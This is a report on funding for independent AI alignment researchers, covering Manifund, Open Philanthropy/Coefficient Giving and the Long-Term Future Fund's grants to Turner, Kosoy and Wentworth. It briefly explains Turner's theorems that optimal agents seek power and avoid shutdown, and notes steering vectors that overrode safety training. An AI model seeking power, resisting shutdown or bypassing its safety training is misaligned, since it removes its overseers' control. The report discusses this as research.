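Manifund still intends to publish grants in 2026, but it wants regrantors to provide some of the money. People with at least $50,000 to give can join as self-funded regrantors. They choose the grants, while Manifund provides fiscal sponsorship, gets the agreements signed and sends the payments. This arrangement is especially useful for people who give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that usually pays only registered charities.

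Manifund also hopes that employees of AI companies, who have been some of its best regrantors, will pay for part of their own budgets now that they can sell some of their shares. It tried this with Leo Gao, who wanted to fund ambitious ideas that other funders might avoid. When Manifund published *find funding fast*, he had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety. At $7,500 a month, each grant would pay a researcher for about six weeks. Manifund plans to look for applicants itself, perhaps by paying scouts or by using language models to search a database of everyone in AI safety. That might help researchers who don't already know a regrantor.

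The size of the donor-funded budgets depends on how much Manifund raises. Manifund first proposed that if it raised $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each, with more for those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. It later listed more than 30 people it would like to give $50,000 each if it raised $2 million, though some had not yet agreed. The list includes Bloom and Long.

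More regrantors would give a newcomer a better chance of finding one who understands the work. But a regrantor with $50,000 could pay a researcher $7,500 a month for less than seven months, even if she funded nobody else. Self-funded regrantors have more freedom because they don't depend on a new round of fundraising each year. One could promise a researcher two years of pay if she set the money aside.

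## Open Philanthropy's career development and transition grants

Open Philanthropy had enough money to promise researchers several years of pay, and it sometimes did so for those employed by an organisation. Its main programme for individuals paid people to prepare for a career. Recipients could spend the time on real alignment research, but Open Philanthropy expected an employer or a university to fund their work after the grant.

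Open Philanthropy had funded this kind of preparation since at least June 2018. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* describes a $150,000 grant to the institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The institute planned to pay stipends to programmers considering a move into AI safety, and expected each transition to take three to six months.

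Open Philanthropy later ran its own programme for people early in their careers. *Open Philanthropy's Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future* describes the money as primarily for graduate study. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* records about $1.8 million over two years for the February 2021 awards. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.8 million, also over two years. It then opened the programme to people at any career stage and gave it its present name.

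### What the programme pays for

People in any country can apply, whether they already work on global catastrophic risks or want to start. The programme covers degrees, unpaid internships, independent study, postdoctoral posts, professional certificates and time to explore a change of career. Coefficient Giving gives examples of the applicants it would consider, including these:

| Applicant | Plan | Length |
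|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Study for certificates in information security | 3 months |
| Management consultant | Explore ways to reduce catastrophic risks and apply for jobs | 3 months |
| Computational biology PhD | Learn about DNA synthesis screening, a biosecurity measure | 4 months |
| Physics PhD | Learn machine learning and try interpretability projects | 6 months |
| Former senior engineer at an AI company | Study AI risk and explore careers in reducing it | 6 months |
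| Professor in a technical field | Explore ways to contribute to AI safety or governance | 1 year |

The physicist would spend the six months much as a junior researcher on a Long-Term Future Fund stipend would, but the physicist's application has to explain how the activity will help them enter a useful career. The plan can be uncertain, or even unlikely to work, if the applicant has thought about it critically.

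The professor is in the best position to turn the grant into a research agenda, because they have a salaried post to return to after the sabbatical. A doctorate can also give someone several years to work on one agenda. Open Philanthropy was also willing to help students who already had funding if that funding restricted their research or required them to teach. The programme could therefore give a doctoral student more freedom to choose a topic, although the student would still need a supervisor who accepted their choice.

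### Amounts, terms and renewal

The programme has no standard grant. Applicants submit a budget of up to half a page, and Open Philanthropy did not publish a formula like the Long-Term Future Fund's 70% rule. It had no quota of awards and intended to fund every application above its general bar for the programme, though it might turn down promising applicants who had equivalent support from elsewhere. It aimed to decide within six weeks and could sometimes go faster on request.

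By 2026, Coefficient Giving also asked recipients to report any other income they received during the grant, including other grants, and could then change the amount or length of its own award. This prevents two funders from paying for the same months, but it could hurt an independent researcher who wants overlapping grants to protect against a gap in funding. Suppose she has $60,000 for six months and wins another grant after four. If Coefficient Giving takes back the last two months' pay, she loses $20,000 that she could have saved to live on while she next looked for funding.

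The awards are one-off by default, and staff sometimes tell people funded for independent research that a renewal is unlikely. Most awards last less than a year, with PhD funding the main exception. One team member thought this was reasonable because recipients know the terms when they accept, and guessed that most find a paid position within a year.

A recipient who expects no renewal can start looking for a job or another funder well before the money ends, whereas some of the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants in 2023 didn't know that its bar for funding had risen. But a researcher with a three-year plan whose first award lasts six months has to find the other 30 months of pay elsewhere. One critic of Open Philanthropy thought that career changes usually take longer than a year and that few organisations had money to hire people for good work. The critic advised applicants to negotiate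 for two or three years of funding, or find another funder to cover a further year or two, before making a large career change.

Open Philanthropy did offer longer personal support to a few people. Its *Century Fellowship* describes a two-year programme that let people early in their careers work on whatever they thought would have the most impact. The programme has since closed.

### Where recipients went

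Open Philanthropy reported the career programme's spending only as a total, $7,486,651 from 2022 to June 2025, without naming or counting the recipients. It is impossible to tell from this total how much paid for alignment research or what share of recipients found a job.

The programme was fairly small. The $6.7 million for 2022 to 2024 comes to about $187,000 a month. That total may already include the $4.8 million from February 2022; if it doesn't, the average rises to about $321,000. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund averaged around $490,000 a month even in the lean period from May 2023 to March 2024.

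The best evidence about outcomes is a set of four profiles that Coefficient Giving published:

- Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft and took a master's degree in machine learning. She now tests AI models at the UK government's AI Security Institute.
- Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, received support for a three-to-six-month move into technical AI safety. He now works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
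- Robi Rahman spent four months on part-time study and internships while finishing a master's degree. He then worked at Epoch AI from 2023 to 2025 and is now on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team.
- Cecil Abungu used a grant in 2020 to spend a year moving from constitutional law to AI governance. A second grant, in late 2021, supported his PhD at Cambridge.

All four moved into a job or a degree. Coefficient Giving chose whom to profile, so we can't tell from these cases how often that happens. The profiles do help explain its reasons for the programme. After finishing her degree, Souly co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how easily people can get language models to ignore their safety training. The grant paid for her education, and other institutions supported the research that followed.

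Cai's case is the clearest example of how a transition grant differs from support for a research agenda. He had planned to work through introductory projects in interpretability and other areas of AI safety, but changed his plan when SecureBio offered him an internship. There he built a test of how well AI agents can use biological design tools, and SecureBio then hired him full-time to work on biosecurity evaluations and safeguards. This was an excellent result for a transition grant, but the same job offer might have ended an alignment agenda of his own if he had been two years into one.

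Cai estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. If that is typical, the programme mostly helps people change careers sooner rather than making the change possible, which may still be good value for a few months of living costs.

Abungu is the only one of the four with two grants, and the second paid for a new stage of his career.

### Grants for research itself

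Open Philanthropy also paid some individuals to do alignment research, through awards it listed separately from the career programme's total. It gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability work. It gave Jérémy Scheurer $110,000 for independent alignment research, which it described as part of its strategy to grow the field. *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* records a smaller award of $19,231.

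The descriptions of these grants give no terms. At $10,000 a month, Scheurer's would last 11 months, Nanda's seven and Jermyn's just under two.

Other awards to individuals were closer to the career programme. Open Philanthropy gave Cate Hall $25,000 to study AI and biological risks while preparing to work on one of them. It gave Michael Page $52,500 for several short projects while he explored his options, just after finishing a research fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

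Open Philanthropy could renew an individual's funding, as it did for Daniel Dewey, who received at least two grants. *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* describes $175,000 to continue a website about AI risk and his proposals for safety experiments, following support in May 2021. But Dewey had been Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and few independent researchers were as well known to the people making the decision.

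Much larger and longer awards went through organisations. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, $2,642,273 over four years (about $660,000 a year) to support Nora Belrose's interpretability research, including hiring other researchers to help her. The work still centred on Belrose, but she had four years to train colleagues who might be able to continue it without her.

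An organisation could also make a small research grant more stable. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records a grant of $116,072 in September 2023 to fund a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks. The grant was only slightly larger than Scheurer's, but Marks would work in an established professor's lab.

Some independent researchers received Open Philanthropy's money indirectly. Good Ventures lists $645,750 to FAR AI for the research expenses of projects that Ethan Perez would mentor, and another $2.4 million for more of these projects. More of the indirect funding went through training programmes. Open Philanthropy lists four grants for MATS totalling about $5.8 million, not much less than the career programme spent from 2022 to 2024.

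Open Philanthropy mostly separated technical research from what it called capacity-building, which includes training people and supporting their careers. Its other capacity-building programme for AI risk could make small grants to individuals, but was not meant mainly for technical research. Open Philanthropy expected to find most grants through its own searches and contacts, and almost never funded unsolicited proposals outside its listed programmes. This probably saved its few technical grantmakers a lot of time, but it left independent researchers without a regular place to apply for another year of funding for a research agenda.

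### The 2025 call for technical research

In early 2025 there was, for a few months, a place to apply. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Its terms suited research better than those of the career programme:

| | Career programme | 2025 technical call |
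|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preparing for or changing a career | Research projects, labs and organisations |
| Size of grant | No published range | Usually $50,000 to $5 million |
| Term | Mostly under a year, longer for PhDs | Usually six months to two years for a single project |
| Target for a decision | Six weeks | About two months, with a first reply in two weeks |
| Applications | Open all year | Closed on 15 April 2025 |

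Individuals could apply for the project grants, which covered salaries for the applicant and any collaborators. The published terms did not require a university or a charity as host. Thane Ruthenis's two-year plan, at $7,500 a month, would have cost $180,000, which fits the size and term of these grants. Open Philanthropy suggested the career programme to individuals who wanted to build a career in one of the research areas, so someone who needed training first would probably have applied to that programme instead.

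The topics were a bigger obstacle. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual research on AI risk, new long-shot approaches to aligning superhuman AI, and redesigning language models to be easier to understand. It encouraged applicants considering several topics to avoid these three. Ruthenis's theory would probably have fallen under one of them, as would much of independent researchers' theoretical work. Open Philanthropy was more open to theory about how a model's internal structure develops during training, and in interpretability it particularly wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the method Joseph Bloom had switched to in 2023.

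Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes many years, or even decades, to produce usable techniques. Two years of funding would still have been a big improvement on the usual stipend. But the call was partly an experiment to measure demand, so a successful applicant had no reason to expect the same call again when the money ran out.

Open Philanthropy's earlier call for alignment research funded many university researchers. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* reports $16.6 million in awards in April 2022, and the interpretability recipients include researchers at Stanford, Princeton and Toronto. They could apply for a project grant while still drawing a university salary, an advantage independent researchers lacked even under the same rules.

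### What Coefficient Giving offers in 2026

The career programme changed little when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving listed it among its funding opportunities that December. The range of activities and the six-week target stayed the same, and the main published additions are the rule about other income and the four profiles. Coefficient Giving also cut the maximum length of the proposal and the personal statement from 500 words each to 250. This makes applying quicker, but 250 words is very little space to explain an unfamiliar theory.

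In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a UK organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Coefficient Giving would still make the final decisions.

Coefficient Giving's newest offer, *Project Tailwind*, is a call for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a blog post from September 2026, quotes offers of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. An independent researcher who wants to turn an agenda into an organisation could ask for far more than any stipend would pay, but would have to spend much of their time hiring and managing people.

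BlueDot Impact has a separate programme, *Career Transition Grants*, for people who want to change careers. It offers $20,000 to $200,000 for full-time work and makes decisions in about two weeks. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. It generally won't pay for degrees, and recipients who find a full-time job return whatever they haven't spent. BlueDot also accepts "a sustained independent contribution" as an alternative to a job, but each grant covers a defined period, so a recipient who stays independent will presumably need another funder afterwards.

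## Alexander Turner's grants: power-seeking and shard theory

Alexander Turner moved from grants to a salaried job, as Open Philanthropy hoped its career grantees would, but his grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund and paid for research. He worked on four topics between 2020 and 2023. The fund kept supporting him, although Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the grants, doubted most of the research directions he chose.

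### Side effects and power

Turner switched his doctorate at Oregon State University to AI alignment in early 2018. He first worked on how to stop an AI system from doing damage that its instructions don't mention. A robot whose only goal is to clean a room quickly has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase. Nobody can list everything it shouldn't break, so Turner looked for a general way to measure an action's impact.

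Earlier work had measured how much an action changes the state of the world. Turner objects on his website, TurnTrout, that a bomb in an empty desert changes the world without mattering to anyone. He thought an action matters because it changes what someone can achieve. His method, attainable utility preservation, gives an AI system a set of random side goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Suppose a system could score 0.9 on the side goals if it did nothing, but only 0.5 after getting a crate stuck in a corner. The penalty is proportional to the difference, 0.4, so the system will go around the crate if the detour loses less reward than the penalty would take away. By 2020 Turner had made the method work in a fairly complex game. The system learned to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns, though nobody had penalised it for touching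 them.

From autumn 2019 he also studied power. Alignment researchers had long argued that an AI system with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve much once someone turns it off. Turner wanted a proof. He used Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. He defined the power of a state s as:

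POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting there could collect. E is the average over many possible reward functions. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there could do well on average across many possible goals.

Suppose an agent must choose between an "off" state, which it can never leave, and a room with doors to three other states, which are also permanent. The reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number, while the room has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three. For three-quarters of the possible reward functions, the best of the four permanent states is behind one of the doors, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will enter the room.

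Turner proved results like this for every environment with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut down the agent. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2021 and a more general version in 2022. But the 2021 theorems describe optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward. Training a neural network on a reward doesn't usually produce an optimal policy, and the network may not pursue reward at all. In October 2024 Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, because it might mislead people about how real AI systems will behave.

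### Shard theory, and the turn to experiments

In early 2022 Turner got to know Quintin Pope, a researcher at his university who had attended his reading group and was sending him long, ambitious documents. Turner told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that the ideas had seemed far-fetched until he realised Pope was pointing out real confusions. Together they developed shard theory.

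Many older arguments about AI risk concern what goal an advanced system will have. Pope and Turner thought training produces many smaller influences on behaviour, which they called shards. Each becomes active in situations like those in which training strengthened it. For example, most people learn to care about a friend while with that friend, so the theory predicts they will care more when the friend is in sight. To predict an AI system's behaviour, one would work out which shards the situation activates rather than the best way to achieve a single goal. Turner concluded that an AI system's values might not have to be perfect, since a strong concern for people could influence its decisions alongside other motives.

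One critic complained that the theory's advocates were neglecting the most interesting question, how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. The question matters for safety because the older arguments apply again if the shards eventually merge into one goal. Another critic thought the theory just restated the common assumption that neural networks are sets of rules of thumb. Turner replied that he was interested in how simple rules interlock and gradually build intelligence.

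At the end of 2022, after less than a year on shard theory, Turner switched to experiments. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect. He was also tired of arguing on LessWrong, where he had published the theory, and later said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Andrew Critch, one of the designers of the S-process, had persuaded him that online arguments achieve little. Critch advised him to use the theory to do something other people couldn't, and then explain how.

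Turner and two MATS scholars, whom he names as Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, looked for shards in an existing neural network that moved a mouse through mazes containing cheese. They expected the network to have several goals that depended on the situation, and concluded that it did. In one maze, the network's choices were split between the cheese and the right-hand side. When the researchers subtracted a pattern of activity they called the cheese vector, the mouse headed away from the cheese. By setting a single number inside the network to 5.5, they could also often send the mouse to a chosen place.

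Turner's team then applied the idea to GPT-2-XL, a language model. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a steering vector, v.
3. While the model is writing something else, add a multiple of v to its activations, so that h becomes h + cv.

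The "Love" minus "Hate" vector makes the model's writing more positive without further training. The team reported that the method achieved the best results yet at turning negative text positive and removing toxic language, with little effect on unrelated tasks. Other researchers had introduced the term "steering vector" in 2022.

### Five awards from one fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report by Bergal and colleagues lists these awards:

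| Year | Amount | Purpose | Turner's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $30,000 | Understanding when and why AI designs seek power | Doctoral student |
| 2021 | $30,000 | Formalising the side-effects problem | Doctoral student |
| 2022 | $31,500 | 12-month supplement to a research fellowship | Fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley |
| 2023 | $115,411 | Steering vectors, for a team of five | Team leader |
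| 2023 | $220,000 | A year of shard theory and interpretability research | Independent researcher |

The awards for 2020 to 2022 total $91,500, or about $2,500 a month over three years. Turner could hardly have lived on that alone, but he also had a place at a university. No single grant covered his work on power-seeking, which took almost three years. The $220,000 award was the first to pay him a full-time stipend.

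The money also arrived late for shard theory. Turner and Pope were developing it in 2022, when the fund's only award to Turner was the fellowship supplement. The award that mentions shard theory is dated January 2023, just after he had turned to experiments. Pope was doing a doctorate on another subject. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk research, introduced him as a leading shard theorist whose doctoral work applied language-processing techniques to biological data. Lightspeed's list includes $10,800 for alignment research by someone called Pope, who may be the same person.

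### Why Habryka backed work he doubted

Habryka disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research. The work on power had not excited him, and shard theory did not excite him much either. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner did good work in whatever direction he chose, and kept finding more interesting things there than Habryka had expected. Habryka thought it was more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict.

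This was a judgement of the person, which suited someone who changed topics as often as Turner did. A funder who cared mainly about side-effects research might have dropped him when he moved on, or given him a reason to continue work he no longer believed in. Turner's later views partly support Habryka's doubts. In 2024 he thought the side-effects work had not yet mattered for advanced AI, because a robot running on a language model would probably understand that nobody wants their vases broken. Habryka regretted that the very formal presentation of the power theorems had led people to read too much into them, and he believed Turner regretted it too.

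But Habryka liked steering vectors. He considered them an obvious thing to try and wanted many more people to work on them. Turner has said he would not have attempted the maze project without shard theory, so the fund might have missed the result Habryka liked most if it had supported only directions he believed in.

Backing Turner himself did little for shard theory, however. Habryka wasn't especially interested in the theory, so he had no obvious reason to look for someone else to develop it when Turner moved on.

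### The last award and the job at Google DeepMind

The fund had approved the $220,000 but not yet paid it when Bergal and colleagues wrote their report, in July 2023 or later. *Alexander Turner*, a grant summary from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which has the same grantmakers, says Turner had "already produced one paper out of this grant". That suggests he received at least some of the money, but the paper could have come out of work that overlapped with the team's grant.

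Turner probably didn't need the full year's stipend. He was a research scientist at Google DeepMind as of November 2023, according to TurnTrout. Even if the stipend ran from the award date in January, he started the job before the year was over. If it ran from the summer, he had used less than half of it by then.

The job offered things that a stipend couldn't. Under the fund's usual 70% rule, $220,000 corresponds to an industry salary of about $314,000, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund cited his earning potential to justify a stipend that was high by its standards. A permanent job also had no renewal date. For his kind of research, access to the company's models may have mattered as much as the pay. Turner and a colleague, Mark Kurzeja, tried to use steering to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, Google's language model, but it didn't work. He later helped develop a way to train models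 to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's stated opinion, and the team tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version changes the model's internal activations, which an outside researcher could do with open models but not with Gemini.

Turner's reasons for leaving theory predated the job by about a year, and none of them was about money. A better grant probably would not have kept him working on shard theory.

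Turner worked at Google DeepMind for about two and a half years. He resigned in June 2026, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner says he left because Google had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had campaigned against the deal inside the company for months. In mid-July he was unemployed and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. The job had lasted longer than any of his grants, but it also ended for reasons unrelated to his research.

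### Who carried the work on

Turner continued to mentor MATS scholars after he joined Google DeepMind. He runs the group, Team Shard, with another researcher, Alex Cloud, according to his comment in *All of TurnTrout's Comments + Replies*. MATS's *Alex Turner* lists the results of successive rounds. After the maze project and GPT-2-XL, scholars steered Llama-2, a larger language model. The next group found steering vectors automatically, including some that overrode a model's safety training. In summer 2024 the team developed gradient routing, which confines a capability to a chosen part of a network during training so that developers can remove it later. By 2025 scholars were working on permanently removing dangerous knowledge from models. MATS gave Turner collaborators, which his personal stipends had not, and steering research no longer depended on him alone.

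People outside the group took up steering too. By Turner's own count, dozens of follow-up papers appeared in 2023 and 2024. He also sees his idea in Golden Gate Claude, a popular Anthropic demonstration that changed a model's activations so that it kept bringing up the bridge. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied whether people can interpret the features that steering methods discover. They searched for individual neurons linked to concepts such as "cat", whereas Turner's team subtracted one prompt's activations from another's. Their paper therefore shows that interest in steering had spread, but not that the interest came from Turner's team.

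Shard theory spread much less as a research programme. In 2024 Turner still thought it was broadly correct, but wrote that its most interesting parts remained unexplored, and he hoped to supervise someone who would formalise it. It has had some influence, since the maze experiments tested it and many LessWrong readers liked the original posts. But Turner and Pope had spent most of their effort explaining the basic intuitions, and Turner believed many readers still misunderstood them.

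The steering team's funding probably explains only part of this difference. Split evenly among five people, $115,411 is about $23,000 each, including travel and office space, so nobody could have lived on it for long. Steering was also far easier for others to adopt than shard theory. Anyone who can run an open language model can try it with one pair of prompts and see whether the output changes. To test shard theory on a chatbot, researchers first have to decide what its shards are, which Turner finds less obvious than for the maze network. He also wished he had set out the theory as clear propositions, so critics could say which one was wrong, and had called it a "frame" instead of a theory.

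More paid time might have helped with those last problems, because turning loose intuitions into precise claims is slow work. But the $220,000 award would have let Turner spend a year on this, and he chose to run experiments, which the award also covered. Pope might have made better use of a long grant for shard theory in 2022, when he was one of its two main authors and was writing a doctorate on something else.

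## Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth: two theoretical agendas on stipends

The Long-Term Future Fund supported Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth on quite different terms, though both work on theories that take years to develop. Oliver Habryka could judge Alexander Turner's work even when he disagreed with its direction, but Kosoy's research is so mathematical that he mostly had to trust other people's opinion of it.

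### Guarantees for a learning agent

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that learn about their surroundings and act to achieve goals. She calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application on Manifund, she says the theory should help researchers analyse threats from unaligned AI agents and let them prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that an alignment method works.

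Learning theory already has guarantees for simple cases. Many of them limit an agent's regret, the reward it loses because it didn't know the best strategy from the start:

Regret(T) = T × V* − total reward over T rounds

V* is the average reward per round from the best strategy. Under a typical theorem, regret grows no faster than the square root of T. In the simplest version, an agent loses at most 10 units over 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. In the long run, it does almost as well as an agent that knew the best strategy all along.

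Such theorems usually assume that the real world is one of the possibilities the agent considers. This is hard to satisfy if the world contains another agent just as sophisticated, because each would need a complete model of something that is modelling it. Researchers call this the grain of truth problem. Kosoy's approach to it uses infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent picks the plan π with the best worst case:

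max over π of (min over μ in H of E_μ[reward from π])

H is the set of all worlds μ that fit what the agent knows, and E_μ is the expected value in one of them.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a back road, which always earns it 0.6, or the main road, which earns 1 if a rival robot stays away and 0 if it doesn't. The robot can't model the rival in detail, but it has learned that the chance of the rival staying away is at least 70% on any day. The main road is therefore worth at least 0.7 on average, so the robot takes it. If it knew only that the chance was at least 50%, the main road's worst-case average would be 0.5, and the robot would take the back road. In both cases it is guaranteed an average of at least 0.6 without knowing how the rival makes decisions.

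Guarantees about learning are harder to get when a mistake is permanent. A robot can't learn by trial and error which bridge will collapse under it. Kosoy calls these situations traps, and part of her agenda is about how an agent could use reasoning to avoid them.

A proof covers only agents that meet its assumptions, and a trained neural network may not meet them. Evan Hubinger, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, raised this problem in 2021 about a different theoretical design, Michael Cohen's cautious AI agent. He suspected that its guarantees would fail for deep learning, because developers have little control over what kind of agent training produces. He still thought such work was valuable for understanding which designs are possible. Kosoy hopes to narrow the gap with a theory that might explain why deep learning generalises so well, or lead to competing algorithms with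 strong guarantees. Both are still goals, so Hubinger's objection applies to much of her agenda too.

### Concepts that different minds share

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds, including AI systems, tend to find the same high-level concepts. For example, two people who grew up on different continents both have the concept of a tree, though they have never seen the same tree. Wentworth thinks this happens because some summaries of the world are useful to almost anyone who has to predict it.

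A bent coin gives a simple example. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time. One observer sees 1,000 flips and another sees a different 1,000. They have no data in common, but each will probably estimate the chance of heads at between 67% and 73%. The coin's bias is a natural summary for two reasons:

- Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch of flips by looking at the other.
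- Either batch is enough to work out the bias, at least approximately.

Wentworth's theory uses conditions like these to show when two minds' concepts must match. Suppose one observer has a concept A that, like the bias, captures everything the two batches have in common. The other observer has a concept B that anyone can work out from either batch alone. If someone who knew A were still uncertain about B, looking at one batch would settle B and so reveal something new about the other batch. But A already captures everything the batches share, so this can't happen, and anyone who knows A can work out B. The full mathematics must also cover concepts that meet these conditions only approximately.

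If the hypothesis is true of the concepts that matter for safety, researchers might be able to find an AI system's concept of a person, or of what people want, and use it to control what the system does. Wentworth's essay "Alignment By Default" goes further and argues there is a real chance a trained model would use concepts so close to ours that it would turn out aligned without much special effort.

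It is much less clear than with the coin that every mind would arrive at the same concept of what people want. A system can also understand a concept without caring about it. Experiments on neural networks could show whether they share our concepts, but not what they will do with them.

### How the fund judged the two researchers

In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis. Four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one didn't score it.

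Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that he found the project very exciting, though he didn't expect it to change his mind much about alignment by default. He would have supported Wentworth even if the project had not appealed to him, because he thought researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure" so that they feel free to work on ideas that excite only them. He also mentioned that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought highly of Wentworth's work. Hubinger also worked at MIRI, so the three opinions were not very independent, but few other places had people who could judge this kind of theory.

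Habryka was much less confident in his evaluation of Kosoy. He wrote in the 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues that he had engaged relatively little with the core of her agenda. He had found nobody who could explain it fairly simply, although he had heard that a podcast interview with her was a better place to start than her earlier material. He relied on positive references and on her comments in other online discussions, which suggested that she understood the alignment problem deeply. His best guess was that her work would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, but he was deferring to others so much that he didn't particularly trust his own predictions.

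Funders can reasonably rely on references when the alternative is to fund only work that a generalist can follow. But a researcher's income then depends on whether a handful of theorists keep up with the work and are willing to vouch for it again.

### Kosoy's funding from 2020 to 2026

The grant that Habryka was explaining paid Kosoy $100,000, half her stipend for two years. MIRI paid the other half, so her full stipend was about $100,000 a year, or $8,333 a month.

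| Date | Source | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | About $100,000, term not published | Kosoy |
| April 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 for half of a two-year stipend | Kosoy |
| April 2023 | MIRI | The other half | Kosoy |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $140,000, including a $50,000 speculation grant | Her research group |
| Undated, probably 2025 or later | Manifund | $0 raised for a third researcher | Her research group |

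If the 2020 grant also lasted two years, it ended about four to six months before the fund approved the next one. MIRI or someone else may have supported her in the meantime.

Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consists of her and Alex Appel, who also goes by Diffractor. In her Manifund application, Kosoy says they spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly, while the others funded CORAL.

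The application is undated, but neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for late 2023 nor its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes Kosoy or CORAL, so her mention of that fund's money probably refers to the 2025 award. If MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund each paid $50,000 during the year she describes, her original stipend had become only a quarter of the group's spending.

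Having five funders protects CORAL if one of them leaves, as the Long-Term Future Fund has since done. But two mathematicians also have to keep all five funders convinced, or at least informed.

Kosoy wanted the Manifund money to pay a third researcher's salary, administrative costs and conference travel for about a year. She received no donations or comments. Asked how the project might fail, she said they might not find a suitable researcher, the person they hired might not be skilled enough, or the research direction might not work out. Her answer suggests that she expected both recruitment and fundraising to be difficult, but it doesn't show that she found recruitment harder, because the question was about what could go wrong once the project was funded.

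### Wentworth's funding from 2019 to 2026

Wentworth received at least six awards, starting with one in the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2019 round for a theory of abstraction:

| Date | Source | Amount and term | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $30,000 | Unknown |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $35,000, term not published | Unknown |
| Second half of 2021 | Private donor | $50,000 for 6 months | $8,333 |
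| September 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | $180,000 for 12 months | $15,000 |
| January 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 for 12 months | $16,667 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $258,000, including a $200,000 speculation grant, term not published | Unknown |

Hubinger was "absolutely excited" for Wentworth to do open-ended research, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *December 2021*. But the fund worried that such a broad grant might cover work that a charity isn't allowed to pay for, so it recommended the six-month award to the private donor, who paid for it. The fund intended to make similar grants itself in future. Although the source of the money changed, Hubinger evaluated both of the 2021 awards, which gave Wentworth some of the continuity that independent researchers often lack.

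The dates leave several possible gaps in his funding. The six-month award probably ended between February and June 2022, three to seven months before the next decision. The stipend from September 2022 would have run out about four months before the January 2024 award, unless it started late. His speculation grant in the 2025 round has no published date, so it is unclear how soon it followed the end of the 2024 stipend. Savings or unlisted grants could have covered any of these periods.

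Neither Wentworth nor Kosoy appears among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 awards. If they applied, their subject was probably not why they received no award, because the fund recommended $103,000 that year for Eisenstat Research Directions, another mathematical programme, and almost six times as much in 2025.

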